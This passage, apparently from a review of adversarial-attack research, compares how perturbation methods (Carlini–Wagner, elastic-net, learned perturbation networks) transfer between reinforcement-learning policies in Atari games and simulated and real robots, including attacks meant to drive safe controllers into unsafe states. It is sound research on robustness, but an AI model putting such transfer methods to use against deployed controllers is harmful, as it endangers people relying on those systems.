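When Korkmaz computed a new perturbation for every frame, Carlini–Wagner was slightly stronger than elastic-net in BankHeist and RoadRunner. In BankHeist, however, the impact of Carlini–Wagner fell from 0.694 to 0.118 when the direction came from a single frame of the same game, and to 0.022 when it came from another game. An elastic-net direction from another game still had an impact of 0.496. In CrazyClimber, a Carlini–Wagner direction still worked on other frames of the same game, but one from another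 game had almost no impact (0.036, against 0.993 for elastic-net).

The evidence that sensitive directions are shared between games depends on the perturbation method. With elastic-net, the claim holds to some degree in all six games. With Carlini–Wagner, it holds in RoadRunner and Pong and partly in JamesBond, but in the other three games a direction from another game had no more effect than Gaussian noise of the same length. One method is enough to show that a shared direction exists, so the Carlini–Wagner failures don't refute Korkmaz's claim. But they suggest that the shared directions are of a particular kind and that a policy's nearest decision boundary often lies in some other direction.

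Some of the gap may be luck, since each reused direction comes from one random frame and another frame could give a different figure.

The rescaling also matters. In Li and colleagues' Pong test, Carlini–Wagner scored 0.04 against 0.77 for FGSM, and its frames were the closest to the originals. Korkmaz's Carlini–Wagner perturbations had an impact of 1.0 in the same game. The two studies use different measures, but a method that stops at the smallest change that works will naturally look weaker than one that uses the full perturbation size allowed.

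### A few pixels changed a lot

The fake ball in Huang and colleagues' Pong example suggests why the ℓ1 perturbations of 2017 lost little of their effect when transferred between policies trained with different algorithms. Any policy that has learned to play Pong moves its paddle to meet the ball, so a fake ball may draw the paddle just as well, even if the policy doesn't share the source policy's weights or gradients.

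On this account, the perturbation works more by giving the policy false information than by exploiting a flaw in it. Moving towards the fake ball may be a sensible response to the observation, in which case transfer would be little evidence of what the two networks have in common beyond the game. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.001, by contrast, no pixel changes enough to look like an object, and the effect depends on many small responses adding up in the same direction in both networks.

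One could test this explanation by drawing a ball by hand at the same spot, without using any network's gradient. If the drawn ball reduced the target's return as much as the computed perturbation did, the ℓ1 result could be explained without similar gradients. One could also move the computed pixels to a part of the screen where a ball can't be.

The fake ball can't fully explain the ℓ1 result, because Huang and colleagues illustrate it only in Pong and the result wasn't confined to that game. Korkmaz's elastic-net directions are also sparse, and they did great harm in games whose objects the source policy had never seen, where a false object from the source game would have no obvious meaning. Chen and colleagues found that ℓ1 perturbations also transferred better than ℓ2 and ℓ∞ ones between image classifiers. On handwritten digits, their success rate was nearly 99% when the target was a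 distilled version of the network (retrained to resist attacks). Large changes to a few inputs may transfer well for some more general reason, such as pushing early filters far outside their usual range, but none of these experiments isolates such a reason.

### Perturbations trained against many policies

Attacking several sources at once should favour what they have in common. To see how much this could help, suppose every policy's gradient has the same length and consists of a shared part, with a fraction s of the squared length, and a private part that is perpendicular to everyone else's. The cosine between a target's gradient and the average gradient of K source policies is then

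s / √(s + (1 − s)/K)

Most of the gain from adding sources comes from the first few. With s = 0.3, the cosine is 0.30 with one source, 0.45 with five and 0.52 with twenty. It cannot exceed √s, about 0.55, because adding sources doesn't help predict the part unique to the target.

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning with Domain Randomization*, applied this idea to two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and the two-legged Walker2d. They didn't compute a gradient at each step. They trained a second neural network that receives the robot's observation and outputs a perturbation of at most ε per input. Its training objective was to minimise the return of a whole set of substitute policies, which varied in one respect at a time:

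- dynamics: 21 sets of body masses
- reward: five functions that ask for different behaviour
- action space: from two fewer outputs than the robot needs to three more, with the surplus discarded
- algorithm: DDPG, SAC, PPO and NAF, a form of Q-learning for continuous actions
- network: two, three or four layers

The attacks were then tested on a policy from a condition held out of training. When the dynamics, network or action space was unknown, the perturbation network trained on varied policies did at least as well as one trained on a single substitute, and usually better. Sometimes it did more harm than white-box FGSM or PGD. Those attacks don't set an upper limit on transfer, because they work on one frame at a time, whereas the trained network learned to reduce the return over a whole episode.

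Varying the reward didn't reliably improve transfer. In Walker2d the reward functions set different target speeds, from standing still to moving at 10, so the substitute policies behaved differently. A perturbation that stops one walker from running might help another whose task is to stand still. Pan and colleagues still found some harm in Walker2d, and conclude that hiding the reward function would be a useful defence. In the formula, a different task may reduce s.

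Varying the algorithm also gave mixed results. On HalfCheetah with ε = 0.2, an attacker trained against a SAC policy harmed a DDPG target more than one trained against a DDPG policy did. Pan and colleagues suggest that SAC explores better and so reveals more about where agents are weak. Training against several algorithms didn't always beat training against one, and neither did varying everything at once.

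The reported cross-algorithm comparison covers only DDPG, NAF and SAC, which belong to the same family, so it doesn't show whether training against many policies would close the gap between algorithm families. Adding PPO as a held-out target would have tested that.

### What the perturbation tries to achieve

The clearest sign that an attack's objective affects how well it transfers comes from a robot experiment by Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*. They attacked controllers trained to earn reward while keeping safety violations, such as speeding, below a limit. Their main attack tries to make the next state look unsafe. A learned model predicts the next observation from the action the attacker's own policy would take, and a second learned model scores how unsafe that observation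 is. An alternative attack pushes the action as far as possible from the one the policy would normally take.

They ran both attacks on a small wheeled robot, first with gradients from the robot's own controller and then with gradients from the attacker's substitute policy. The cost is the share of a 300-step drive that the robot either spent breaking a speed or turning limit or missed because it had left the track. Random noise of the same ε gave a cost of 8.0%.

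| Objective | Gradients from the target | Gradients from the substitute | Share of the effect beyond noise that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the action as much as possible | 83.9% | 34.7% | 35% |
| Make the next state unsafe | 81.9% | 65.2% | 77% |

The two objectives did almost the same harm when the attacks used the target's gradients, so the gap in the last column can't come from one attack being stronger, as the gap in *ARB4WM* could. Two policies may respond to the same perturbation with different wrong actions, and only some wrong actions are dangerous. An objective that aims at a dangerous outcome might therefore lose less of its effect in transfer, though Fan and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

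Each white-box figure comes from only five drives, and the substitute figures from only ten for the first objective and 19 for the second. Fan and colleagues pooled drives from several sessions. The two attacks may also have used different numbers of gradient steps, since in their simulations the action-changing attack took 100 steps and the other took 25. If the robot test kept those settings, the attack with more steps lost more in transfer, as the overfitting account predicts.

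In simulation, Fan and colleagues tested whether the attacker needs recordings of the target itself. Each attack learned its models from 20 recorded episodes, plus the attacker's own practice in the same environment. Over 11 pairs of independently trained policies at three perturbation sizes, attacks using recordings of a different policy caused a median of 1.03 times the safety cost of attacks using the target's own recordings. Attacks using a different policy's recordings did better than random noise in 25 of 33 cases, and those using the target's own did so in 19. Both attacks used a substitute's gradients, so the ratio isn't a share of the white-box effect. The substitutes and targets were all variants of PPO, so the result concerns transfer within one algorithm.

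The choice of objective may matter less between closely related models. *BadWAM* (2026) covers robot models that predict future camera images as well as actions. Two kinds of perturbation transferred between variants of these models: those meant only to disrupt the actions, and those meant to disrupt the actions while leaving the predicted images intact. Transferred attacks were 2.0 to 4.7 percentage points weaker than attacks optimised on the target. In the action-only tests, the robots still completed 64% to 71% of their tasks under transferred perturbations, so even the direct attacks left them succeeding more than half the time. A gap of a few points is therefore a larger share of the harm than it would be for an attack that stopped the robot altogether.
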